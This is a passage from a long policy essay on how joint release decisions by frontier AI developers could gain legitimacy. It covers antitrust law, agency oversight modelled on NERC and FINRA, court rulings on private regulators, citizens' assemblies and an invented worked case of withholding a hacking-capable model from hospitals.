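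3. **Public record.** A government official chairs the meetings, and someone keeps a full transcript. The public can read it, apart from material that the law allows officials to withhold.
4. **Approval.** The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose. Both publish their findings.
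5. **Legal protection.** If someone sues the companies under antitrust law, they can defend themselves by proving that they followed the Act and kept to the agreement.
6. **Expiry.** The agreement ends after five years unless officials renew it.

Most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it, but section 708 has no expiry date and remains in force. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 for pandemic medical supplies, and the Department of Energy used it in 2025 to form a consortium on nuclear fuel.

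A release pact could arguably qualify if a model threatened hospitals or power stations, though nobody has tested this in court. The attorney general's finding would be particularly valuable because the four companies would have to explain why they could not simply check their customers' identities, and an official would have to publicly accept their explanation.

Section 708 has serious gaps as a mandate for release decisions. The hospital could attend a meeting but would have no vote and no special right of appeal. The companies could not use the agreement to bind a developer that refused to join. A five-year term is also far too long when a model's lead may last only months, so the sponsor should insist on an earlier end. The procedure also depends on the administration wanting an agreement, and in September it was not clear that the Trump administration did.

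*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending a different law, which gives joint research ventures some protection but excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could add an exception for restrictions demonstrably linked to a specific danger, provided the process was open, limited in time and subject to review. Unlike section 708, the exception would not require a finding about national defence, but Congress would first have to pass it.

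### Recognising a code of practice

The European Union has done more than give permission. Its AI Act imposes duties on every developer that sells general-purpose models in Europe, and a code of practice explains how to meet them.

The European Commission's AI Office invited independent experts to write the code, and about a thousand participants could comment. Drafting took roughly ten months and finished in July 2025, more than two months late. The Commission and the member states then judged the code adequate. Developers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others must show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

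That chapter requires each developer to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, assess its models against that level, and report to the AI Office. Developers do not vote on one another's releases. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that break their duties under the Act.

The code therefore has a stronger democratic basis than an industry pact, because elected legislators created the duties and a public body enforces them. But each developer still proposes its own level of acceptable risk, and the AI Office has to know enough to recognise when that level is too high. The code also doesn't help a hospital that wants a withheld model, because the safety chapter is designed to stop dangerous releases.

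### Licensing private regulators

Governments can also license private regulators to check developers, as Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, a government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of harmful incidents. It licenses regulators that show they can achieve those results, and requires every developer to hire one. The regulators choose their own methods and compete for the developers' business. The government inspects them and can take away their licences.

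A private regulator could hire better engineers than a civil-service salary would attract. It could also change its tests in a week, while an agency might need months to amend a rule.

The danger is that developers will hire the most lenient regulator. Suppose that of every 100 risky models, two licensed regulators would each stop 10 and a third would stop only 2. Developers would have a reason to hire the third. The government is supposed to notice that regulator's worse results and withdraw its licence, but if the harm is a rare catastrophe, the lenient regulator may have a perfect record for years. Regulatory markets should therefore work better for frequent, measurable harms such as fraud than for the dangers that people usually cite to justify a release pact. For rare dangers, the government would have to test some models itself and compare its findings with the private regulators'.

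California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would similarly have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The attorney general could have withdrawn the designation if an organisation lost its independence from the industry or its methods became obsolete.

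The protection against lawsuits was meant to attract developers, but it also shows how public recognition of a private body can harm other people. A patient whose records were stolen with the help of a certified model might have had a weaker case because a private organisation had approved the model. Legislators reworked the bill before the governor signed it in 2026, so anyone assessing the law should start with what effect a certificate now has in court and who can revoke it.

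In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed separating testing from the final decision. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside tests for much the same dangers as in his November outline. A government agency could run the tests, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, or private organisations could, if the government authorised and inspected them. Either way, the government could block a model whose risks it found unacceptable.

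This addresses the problem of authority better than a certificate from a private body, because engineers would measure the danger and a public official would decide whether to accept it. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A developer that has quarrelled publicly with the president has good reason to want them. But the power he described would only let the government stop a release, not make a company supply the hospital.

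### How electricity rules get their authority

In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The industry's reliability rules had been voluntary. Congress made them compulsory in 2005, and the following year the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose a private non-profit, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write them. A rule takes effect in the United States as follows:

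1. Technical experts draft a standard. Utilities, large customers, regulators and others vote on it in separate groups, so that one group cannot win merely by sending more voters.
2. NERC's board, which is independent of the power companies, adopts the standard and sends it to FERC.
3. FERC considers whether the standard is fair and in the public interest. By law, it must give weight to NERC's technical expertise but must not defer to NERC about the effect on competition.
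4. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject but cannot write one itself.
5. An approved standard binds every power company it covers, including those that voted against it. NERC can fine a company for a violation, and the company can ask FERC to review the fine.

FERC used these powers in March 2007, when it approved 83 of the first 107 standards and told NERC to improve 56 of those 83.

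The rule about competition would suit AI well. An agency should usually believe a consortium's engineers when they say that a test reliably measures hacking ability. But it should independently check any claim that small developers can easily afford the safeguards, because the engineers' employers would benefit from a rule that small developers couldn't afford.

Approval takes time, even when the regulator is in a hurry. In April 2013 attackers shot at the Metcalf electrical substation in California and disabled 17 transformers. On 7 March 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) gave the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the private body that writes grid standards, 90 days to write one on physical security. NERC submitted it in May, and FERC approved it on 20 November, more than eight months after the order and 19 months after the attack. Power companies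 then needed time to comply.

A rule that takes 19 months is still useful for a substation, which stays in place for decades, but a model may have been overtaken twice in that time. This kind of approval therefore suits the consortium's test and its limit of 50 better than it suits a decision on one model.

### How brokers discipline one another under a public agency

Since 1938 Congress has let associations of brokers discipline their members under the supervision of the SEC. The main association today is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Hassabis took as his model for an AI standards body. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to join it. When FINRA proposes a rule, the SEC normally invites comments and has 45 days to decide, which it can extend to a maximum of 240. A disciplinary case goes through these stages:

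1. FINRA's staff investigate a broker and bring a complaint.
2. A panel hears the case. It usually consists of a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people from the industry.
3. The panel can fine, suspend or bar the broker, who can appeal to a council inside FINRA.
4. The broker can then go to the SEC, which examines the facts and the law for itself. It can cancel or reduce the penalty.
5. A broker who still objects can go to a federal appeals court.

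People who understand the business make the first decision, but their decision isn't final. This largely answers the objection in the coal case.

However, only people whom FINRA has punished can use these appeals, so an investor who thinks a broker was treated too leniently cannot. If Congress copied the system for AI, a developer could challenge an order to withhold its model, but the hospital could not unless the law said so. Legislators should therefore give refused customers a right of appeal, or at least let an organisation that represents them appeal.

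When an agency should review the consortium's decision depends on whether the decision can be undone. If the consortium withholds a model, the order can take effect at once and an agency can review it within, say, ten days, because the company can still release the model if the agency overturns the order. If the consortium allows a company to publish a model's weights, an agency should review the decision before publication, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

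### What the courts now accept

Several recent legal challenges have tested how much power a private body may have under a public agency. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business immediately, so a later review might have come too late. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

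The longest dispute is over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress empowered in 2020 to make and enforce national rules on safety and doping in horse racing, under FTC supervision. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the law unconstitutional in 2022. Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. All three appeals courts that then considered the rule-making power upheld it, but TrueNicks' *Supreme Court Agrees to Review HISA* reports that the Fifth Circuit still objected to the Authority's enforcement powers.

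In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to think again in the light of a case about telephone subsidies, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. It had just ruled there that a private administrator was permissible because the Federal Communications Commission kept "decision-making authority", as Casemine summarises it. The appeals courts have since reached opposite conclusions:

- On 17 December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld the horse racing law again.
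- On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit again struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* explains that the judges thought a private body had received executive power without adequate federal oversight.
- The Eighth Circuit had not issued its new decision when Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* appeared after the June ruling.

The law remains in effect, although an injunction stops the Authority from enforcing it in Louisiana. According to Mondaq, the Supreme Court will probably take the case. Until it does, the safest design for an AI consortium would let the private body propose thresholds and investigate violations, but require an agency to approve any penalty before it takes effect. Waiting for approval would add a modest delay, and every American appeals court that has considered the matter would probably accept this design.

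The horse racing law also gives a public agency, the FTC, control over the Authority's budget. The FTC published the 2026 budget, invited comments and approved it by two votes to none, according to EIN Presswire's *FTC Issues Order Approving 2026 Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority Budget*. If an agency had to approve an AI consortium's budget, the consortium would find it harder to spend members' fees on lobbying or to underfund its own investigators.

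The supervising agency has since become less independent. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. Bracewell's *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions* concludes that the ruling greatly reduces the independence of such agencies. In one respect this strengthens democratic control, because voters choose the president and can hold him responsible for what the agency does. But a president could also press the agency to approve a rule that harms a developer he dislikes. A mandate for AI should require the agency to publish its evidence and reasons, so that a court can tell whether it had grounds other than the president's wishes.

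### Whether a mandate makes capture worse

The main objection to all these arrangements is that the private body may already serve the companies it is supposed to restrain, in which case a mandate would give it public authority. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify standards that harm competition. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies had similar doubts about Amodei's waiver.

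This kind of capture can look reasonable. Suppose the four companies propose that anyone who releases a model scoring above 50 must first spend $20 million a year on monitoring its users. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.1% of it, while one with revenue of $20 million would pay all of it. The agency might approve the rule in good faith because all the experts it consulted worked for the large developers.

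Giving a captured body a public mandate can be worse than giving it none. Without a mandate, the small developer could ignore the rule, and could sue if the four companies tried to enforce it together. Once an agency has approved the rule, the developer has to obey it, and the companies may have legal protection.

The risk that companies will capture their supervisor is a reason to make the supervisor strong, rather than to leave the companies to themselves. A purely private consortium can be captured just as easily, since its members run it, and outsiders have fewer ways to find out. Before an agency approves a threshold, it needs its own engineers who can repeat the test, and enough money to keep them. It should also hear from small developers and people who were refused a model. Legal protection should cover only what the agency has reviewed.

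Outsiders can check whether the supervisor is doing its job by looking at how often it disagrees with the private body. FERC demanded improvements to about two-thirds of the first standards it approved, which is strong evidence that it wasn't approving them automatically. If an agency approved 40 of a consortium's thresholds in a row without changing any, the thresholds might all have been good, but the agency should be able to show this with its own test results.

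Legislators also need a way to take the mandate back. A body that has written the only rules for ten years, and employs most of the people who understand them, is difficult to dismiss even when it has clearly failed. An expiry date helps only if the oversight agency has kept copies of the tests and the evidence and could give them to a replacement.

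## Giving citizens a direct part, including those in other countries

A public mandate puts officials in charge of a consortium, but most citizens can influence those officials only by voting every few years. Some political theorists want citizens to take part directly in decisions about AI, through assemblies chosen by lottery. An assembly could also include people in other countries, who cannot vote for those officials.

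### How a citizens' assembly works

In 2024 Taiwan's government held an assembly on what to do about deepfake advertisements that were defrauding people online. Tang, who was then the digital minister, describes how it worked. Assemblies generally go through four stages:

1. **Selection.** The organisers invite a large random sample of people. From those who volunteer, they draw a group that resembles the population in age, sex, region and so on. Taiwan sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people.
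2. **Evidence.** Experts and interest groups who disagree with one another brief the members and answer their questions.
3. **Deliberation.** Members discuss the evidence in small groups. In Taiwan they sat at tables of ten, with AI as the facilitator, and an idea went forward only if its author convinced the other nine.
4. **Recommendation.** The whole assembly votes. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* recommends looking for common ground that a supermajority can support.

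The steel makers who packed a fire-safety meeting could not have packed an assembly, because no company controls who is invited. But people choose whether to accept, and those who do are probably more interested in the subject than their neighbours. Even a perfectly random group of 447 can easily differ from the population by 5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question by chance, and a group of 100 by 10.

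### An assembly that both sides of a race could believe

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly on how fast frontier AI should advance. It would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

They describe a race among AI companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument American companies and officials use against binding rules at home.

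Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often treat such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, named after a parable of Rousseau's, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will go after a hare.

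The difference depends on what a developer gains by releasing alone. In the earlier example of two developers, a shared delay was worth 3 to each, but releasing alone was worth 4, so both released. If a short lead is instead worth less than a shared delay, say 2, and the other values stay the same, a developer does better by delaying whenever it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to delay too.

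With four developers, each has to trust three others. If a developer thinks each of the others is 80% likely to hold back, the chance that all three will is only about 51%, which is barely enough if a single release would spoil the delay.

Landemore and Tang therefore want verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Embedded evaluators could provide some verification. But the companies hire these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so the evaluators' reports cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Rivals might find it easier to believe an assembly that neither side had picked.

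The argument depends on its assumption about the value of a lead. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. However, a government that expected the winner to dominate the world permanently would value racing alone at 4 or more, and no witness would change its mind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies have promoted the race to fend off regulation, and that the story may misrepresent China's priorities. If that is right, it supports the stag hunt model, though a company can have selfish reasons for describing a race that really exists.

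An assembly would also have trouble acting as a witness, because its members could not inspect a data centre themselves and would depend on evaluators too. They would be better at choosing the evaluators and deciding how much risk is acceptable. About one person in six lives in China, so a globally representative assembly would need many Chinese members, and the US government might not trust them to speak freely.

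### Consulting people and giving them power

An assembly can be perfectly representative and still have no effect on what a company does. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much power an organisation has handed over. Suppose the four companies want to withhold any model that scores above 50 on their hacking test, and an assembly would prefer a limit of 30:

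- **Level 0:** The companies set the limit at 50 without asking anyone.
- **Level 1:** They consult the assembly and do what they like with its answer.
- **Level 2:** The limit becomes 30 unless the companies amend or veto it under rules they fixed beforehand.
- **Level 3:** The limit becomes 30 and the companies cannot veto it, as long as it is lawful and feasible.
- **Level 4:** An assembly with binding power meets automatically in set circumstances, such as when a member is about to deploy a new model.
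- **Level 5:** Democratic bodies also decide when and how assemblies meet, and they check one another.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all experimented with public participation. The numbers below come mainly from Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay of August 2026:

| Exercise | Participants | Question | What the company had to do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
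| Meta's Community Forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | How to deal with bullying in virtual reality | Nothing | 1 |
| Meta's Community Forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | Over 1,000 people each time, from several countries | How chatbots should handle openness with users, cultural sensitivities and stored data | Nothing | 1 |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | How to collect public views on the use of AI | Pay the grants | At most 1 |
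| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | What principles a model should follow | Nothing | Arguably 1 |

Anthropic went furthest in using the answers. It trained a research model on the public's principles, and that model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. The company later used one of the principles in a model it released. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, points to entries on the public's list such as "AI should be more convenient" and concludes that the organisers gave participants too little context.

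Meta has handed over the most power of any company on this scale, because its Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual posts. Ovadya and colleagues place those decisions at Level 4, although Meta did not design the Board to represent the public. They also warn that moving up the levels is risky when the process is poor, because the move binds the organisation to a bad decision.

Since then, the companies have consulted more people without giving up any more control. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about how they use AI and what they hope for from it. Yet the new constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 was written by a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 2025 and changed some of its rules for how models behave. Landemore, who advised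 OpenAI's grants programme, says it fell far short of what a company of OpenAI's reach could support. Neither company used these exercises to ask the public which models it should release, though Ovadya and colleagues list safety thresholds for release among the decisions that may deserve a democratic process.

### What governments do with an assembly's advice

Citizens' recommendations can lose much of their content before they become law, as happened in France. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 randomly chosen people met to work out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions fairly, and they made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to submit these "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the officials who write regulations.

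Macron immediately rejected three of the proposals, and his government weakened many others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights on routes a train could cover in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. In spring 2021 the French news site Reporterre counted only about 10% of the proposals as adopted unchanged. The members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

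The 10% figure is a harsh measure, since a weakened proposal can still change the law substantially. But Macron's promise sounded like Level 3 and turned out much closer to Level 1, partly because nobody had specified when he could reject a proposal. A consortium that promised to "respect" an assembly's limit would be just as free to reject it.

Ireland has often put an assembly's proposals to a referendum. In 2017, 64% of an assembly of 99 citizens voted to allow abortion for any reason, and the following year 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. In March 2024, voters rejected two amendments based on a later assembly's proposals, by 68% and 74%. The government had changed the assembly's wording, so the defeats do not prove that its members had misjudged the public, but they do show why an assembly's approval cannot simply be treated as the public's.

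The Taiwanese assembly had quicker results. According to its organisers, 85% of the members supported a package that included making platforms liable for losses from fraudulent deepfakes. Legislators from several parties then backed a similar law. The government already wanted to act against the fraud, which probably helped.

### Speed, secrecy and who sets the question

France's assembly took nine months, long enough for a competitor to release a model comparable to the one under discussion. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests two ways round this. An assembly can set bounds in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and it can review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. For the consortium, citizens could choose between 50 and 30 a year before any model came near either limit, and a small expert panel could then apply their choice within days.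 This works less well for unforeseen dangers.

Opponents may also fear that citizens will drive the industry away, but the rules proposed by the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, evidently did not keep biotechnology companies out of the city. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) argues that these clear rules attracted companies, though Harvard and MIT would surely have attracted many of them anyway.

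Citizens can choose a limit without seeing secret details, such as a working attack on hospital software, which would be reckless to show to 150 people. They need to know roughly what a model that scores 50 can do, how much harm experts expect from releasing it, and who would go without it if it were withheld. To review a past decision, they could usually wait to see the details until the software's makers had fixed the flaws.

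The organisers' control over the question is harder to deal with. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes a council that includes 100 representative citizens, who would serve two-year terms after three months of training. They would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool supplied partly by frontier AI companies, and experts from government and industry would compile the citizens' training materials. The citizens would have real influence over the choice, but they could do nothing for the hospital if every option let the companies keep a closed list of customers. An assembly on releases should therefore be able to add options and call its own witnesses, and critics of the companies should help choose the evidence.

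### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving assemblies the final say, even when they are fast and well run. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she points out that members change their minds as they learn, which is the purpose of deliberation. Their views then no longer match those of the public, which has not heard the evidence. Everyone else must defer blindly to conclusions they had no part in reaching.

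Suppose 60% of the public wants to keep the hacking model from small hospitals. An assembly starts with the same split, hears from security experts over several weekends, and ends with 70% in favour of giving the hospitals access. The members may well be right, but if their decision is binding, it overrules most of the public without having persuaded anyone outside the assembly. Lafont thinks assemblies should instead challenge existing policies and inform public debate, so that other citizens can make up their own minds.

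One reply to her is that people defer to legislators and judges all the time. This is only a partial answer, because voters can replace a legislator but not someone picked by lottery. It helps that everyone has an equal chance of selection, but for a global assembly of 1,000 people that chance would be about one in eight million. Tang accepts part of the point, saying in remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that even an assembly of 10,000 would leave most people in the world uninvited, and that those people need other places to take part.

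A better reply is to give someone other than the assembly the final decision. Irish voters could reject what an assembly proposed, and a legislature or agency could do the same with an assembly's limit for AI models, provided it had to give reasons. Lafont's objection has little force against an assembly that advises a public body, but it is much stronger against a consortium that adopts an assembly's limit and then claims the public's consent. Yet if the four companies, which sell the product, chose the limit alone, the public would have to defer to them just as blindly.

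### Why a poll is not a mandate

A poll is cheaper than an assembly, and American polls in 2026 show strong support for a more cautious approach to AI development. Austin cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". After the midterm elections, Wiblin reported in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly.

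The Quinnipiac result is more convincing than most because the question mentions that safety may involve trade-offs. But the question is about *independent* standards, and a body run by three developers would hardly be independent. Someone who says AI is advancing too quickly might want a law, a treaty or simply a better job market, and may strongly oppose a pact among competitors.

Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but that they agree much less on how to do it or whom to trust with it. In one survey, they trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry. A mandate has to settle both how to regulate and whom to trust. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, similarly thinks polls offer only broad indications of how people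 may judge different proposals. The 86% give Congress a good reason to act, but they have not authorised anyone to set the limit at 50.

### The people no national mandate reaches

Even if Congress passed an excellent law on releases and an honest agency enforced it, the people outside the United States, about 96% of the world's population, would have had no vote on either. Amodei's plan for companies in democratic countries to coordinate does not solve this, because a company does not represent the voters of its home country, let alone those of other democracies. Patients at an Indian hospital also live in a democracy, but nobody they elect can give orders to a developer in San Francisco.

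If everyone seriously affected by a decision should have some say in it, this is a large gap. Most countries cannot close it by building their own models. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, which leaves about 5% for everyone else. The European Union can at least regulate what companies sell in its large market, but a hospital in Nairobi depends on a government with far less bargaining power.

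China's government has objected to how American companies want to slow down. *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (Eunews, 2026), an essay by the citizens' movement Eumans, reports that the foreign ministry responded to Amodei in September by warning that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had proposed that democratic countries slow down by no more than their lead over China, and that the United States keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Beijing could reasonably see this as a plan to stay ahead. But its objection is not evidence of what Chinese citizens want, since they cannot vote their government out.

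Many governments in the Global South worry at least as much about being left out as about models advancing too quickly. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China, called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and for developing countries to have fair access to the technology. Landemore contrasts a Western emphasis on privacy and precaution with an emphasis on development and control over data more common in Africa and India. A pact to withhold a useful model might therefore meet more resistance in Nairobi than in Paris, even if both cities faced the same danger from hackers.

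Landemore's August essay has a plan for including these people, in three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what AI should do and never do, and produce a draft set of principles within months.
2. People from different countries discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can approve, amend or replace the draft. The United Nations would convene it.

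The result would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

The first stage would be quick because ChatGPT alone has a billion monthly users, but it would miss the roughly two billion people who are not online. It would also let the companies collect and summarise opinions about themselves. Landemore acknowledges that AI models are not neutral summarisers, and cites an Economist investigation that found the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. Weinberg (2026) adds that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. An independent body should therefore run the consultation and keep the original answers so that others can check the summary.

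A global assembly could build on existing work. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were already setting one up, initially to discuss climate change. A global assembly would still need time and money, and governments would have to agree to listen to it.

In the meantime, a consortium could judge applicants from every country by the same criteria, publish its refusals by country, and let a refused hospital in Nairobi appeal on the same terms as one in Ohio. It could also answer questions from foreign regulators, who may know of harms that American officials have no reason to look for. These measures would let the hospital in Nairobi contest a refusal, but its patients would still have had no part in choosing the criteria.

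## A worked assessment of one joint decision

The following case is invented, though parts of it resemble events of 2026. Six leading developers share a test that counts how many of 100 programs a model can break into. They vote five to one to withhold from the public for 180 days any model that breaks into more than 50. Their own best models score about 65. During the 180 days, the six give access to forty organisations they have chosen, mostly large American software makers and banks. The developer that voted against this wanted to sell to anyone whose identity it had checked, but it had promised to follow the majority.

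Two outsiders object. A small developer expects its next model to score 55, and the group member that rents it computing power says the limit will apply to its customers too. A network of 30 hospitals in Kenya asked for access so it could search its old software for flaws, and was refused without explanation.

Real hospitals have made a similar complaint. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida said that healthcare appeared to be absent from Project Glasswing's partner list, even though hospitals rely heavily on other companies' software and can't easily take systems offline to update them. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, including healthcare providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The company estimated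 that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so if the six made that figure a criterion, no hospital network serving only Kenya could qualify.

This is a decision for society. The six have bound one another, the hospitals cannot buy a comparable model elsewhere, and an attack could seriously harm their patients. Suppose the same proposal came before three different bodies:

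- a closed group of the six developers;
- a balanced body of eighteen, made up of the six developers, six users of the models and six members with other interests;
- the same eighteen under a public agency that can send their decisions back.

### Counting the votes

In the closed group, the proposal passes with five of six votes (83%), which is enough under either a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. The objectors have no vote. The six could make their scores more reliable by testing one another's models before release. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Elon Musk proposed such testing in September. It might catch a member that understated its score, but it would also let competitors judge whether the small developer's model is over the limit.

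The balanced body keeps developers to a third of the seats, the customary limit for safety standards. Two-thirds of eighteen is twelve.

| Who votes in favour | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All six developers and nobody else | 6 | Fails |
| Five developers and all six members with other interests | 11 | Fails by one vote |
| The same eleven and one user | 12 | Passes |
| All twelve outsiders and no developer | 12 | Passes |
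| Eleven outsiders and no developer | 11 | Fails by one vote |

The five developers who want the hold therefore need votes from seven of the twelve outsiders. The six users and the dissenting developer can block the hold with their seven votes, so unless the dissenter changes its vote, the five must persuade at least one user.

In return, that user might insist that any hospital that passes the same security checks as the forty can use the model, and that the forty share the flaws they find with others who run the same software. Sharing is a realistic demand. Glasswing's partners originally signed confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic says they asked for. *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Anthropic relaxed the terms in May 2026 after a US congressman asked it to reconsider. The Kenyan hospitals have no member of Congress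 to press their case, so they would benefit if the developers needed a user's vote.

The developers can neither pass nor block a decision alone, as long as everybody votes. If all six oppose a proposal and one outside member is absent, the other eleven fall one vote short. Leaving absences and abstentions out of the count wouldn't change the result, since 11 out of 17 is only 65%. Each outside member therefore needs a substitute. Adding the small developer would make seven developers, and the body would have to grow to 21 members to keep developers to a third of the seats.

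### Ninety days instead of 180

The closed group's hold runs for 180 days without a review. The balanced body could act just as fast on day 0 but would have to justify itself much sooner:

| Day | Balanced body | With a public agency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twelve or more members vote for an emergency hold, on a summary of the evidence | The agency also receives the full evidence |
| 7 | The body publishes its reasons and invites comments | The same |
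| 17 | – | The agency accepts the hold or sends it back |
| 52 | The 45 days of comment end | The same |
| 80 | – | Last day for the members to vote on renewal |
| 90 | The hold expires unless twelve members have voted to renew it | It expires unless the agency has also approved the renewal |

The balanced body has 38 days after the comments close to answer them and vote. If an agency needs ten of those days for its review, 28 remain. The Kenyan hospitals might want longer to comment, and under ANSI's rules an interested party in their country could normally ask for 60 days in total. Comments would then close on day 67, leaving only 23 days before expiry, so the body could reasonably rely on the exception for safety to refuse the extension.

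One 90-day renewal would extend the hold to day 180, as the five developers wanted, but they would have to win a second vote after outsiders had examined their reasons. The expiry date also helps their opponents, because seven members can end the hold on day 90 by refusing to renew it, whereas ending it early takes twelve votes.

A company can extend its own delay without such a vote. Anthropic, for example, has warned that it will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That would hold back only Anthropic's model, whereas an extension by the five developers would also prolong the wait for the dissenter and the small developer.

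### The danger proves overstated on day 60

Suppose an independent laboratory finds on day 60 that the programs in the test had their ordinary defences switched off. With the defences on, the models that scored 65 break into only 15.

| | Closed group | Balanced body | Balanced body under an agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had a say | The six developers | Developers, users and others, with the Kenyan hospitals represented at best by another hospital organisation | The same members, and officials answerable to one country's voters |
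| What they published | The limit, and a statement that safety comes first | The test, limit, votes, dissent, reasons, conflicts of interest and number of refusals | The same, and the agency's own findings |
| Who could appeal | Nobody, though a customer could sue under competition law | Both objectors, to a panel with no ties to developers | Both objectors, to the panel, then the agency and a court, if the law lets them |
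| Who could reverse it | Four of the six, so three of the five must change their minds | Twelve members at any time, or seven by refusing to renew | The same members, or the agency by sending it back |
| What happens after day 60 | The hold can last another 120 days | It ends within 30 days unless twelve members renew it | It ends within 10 days unless twelve members adopt it again with new reasons and the agency accepts them |

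The ten-day limit in the last column matters because, if the hold stayed in force until the eighteen had reconsidered it, seven members could keep it going until day 90 by refusing to agree on anything.

If the laboratory is wrong, a quick reversal under the agency's procedure could put dangerous models on the market 20 days earlier than the balanced body's procedure would. The agency should therefore repeat the test itself before sending the decision back. It can probably do this in a few days if it already has the programs and access to the models.

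ANSI's existing procedure would be too slow for the hospitals. Apart from procedural appeals, an affected party can ask ANSI to withdraw an approved standard because it is unfair or contrary to the public interest. The standards body then has 30 days to answer, and the objector has another 30 to say whether it will continue. A request made on day 60 might get an answer on day 90 and reach ANSI's review board as late as day 120.

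ANSI also generally keeps conditions of sale out of American standards. The eighteen could probably turn their test into a standard, but a list of forty permitted customers would not belong in one. Whether or not they call the result a standard, they should replace the list with published criteria, so that a hospital that wants access can try to meet them.

### If the six had voted to release

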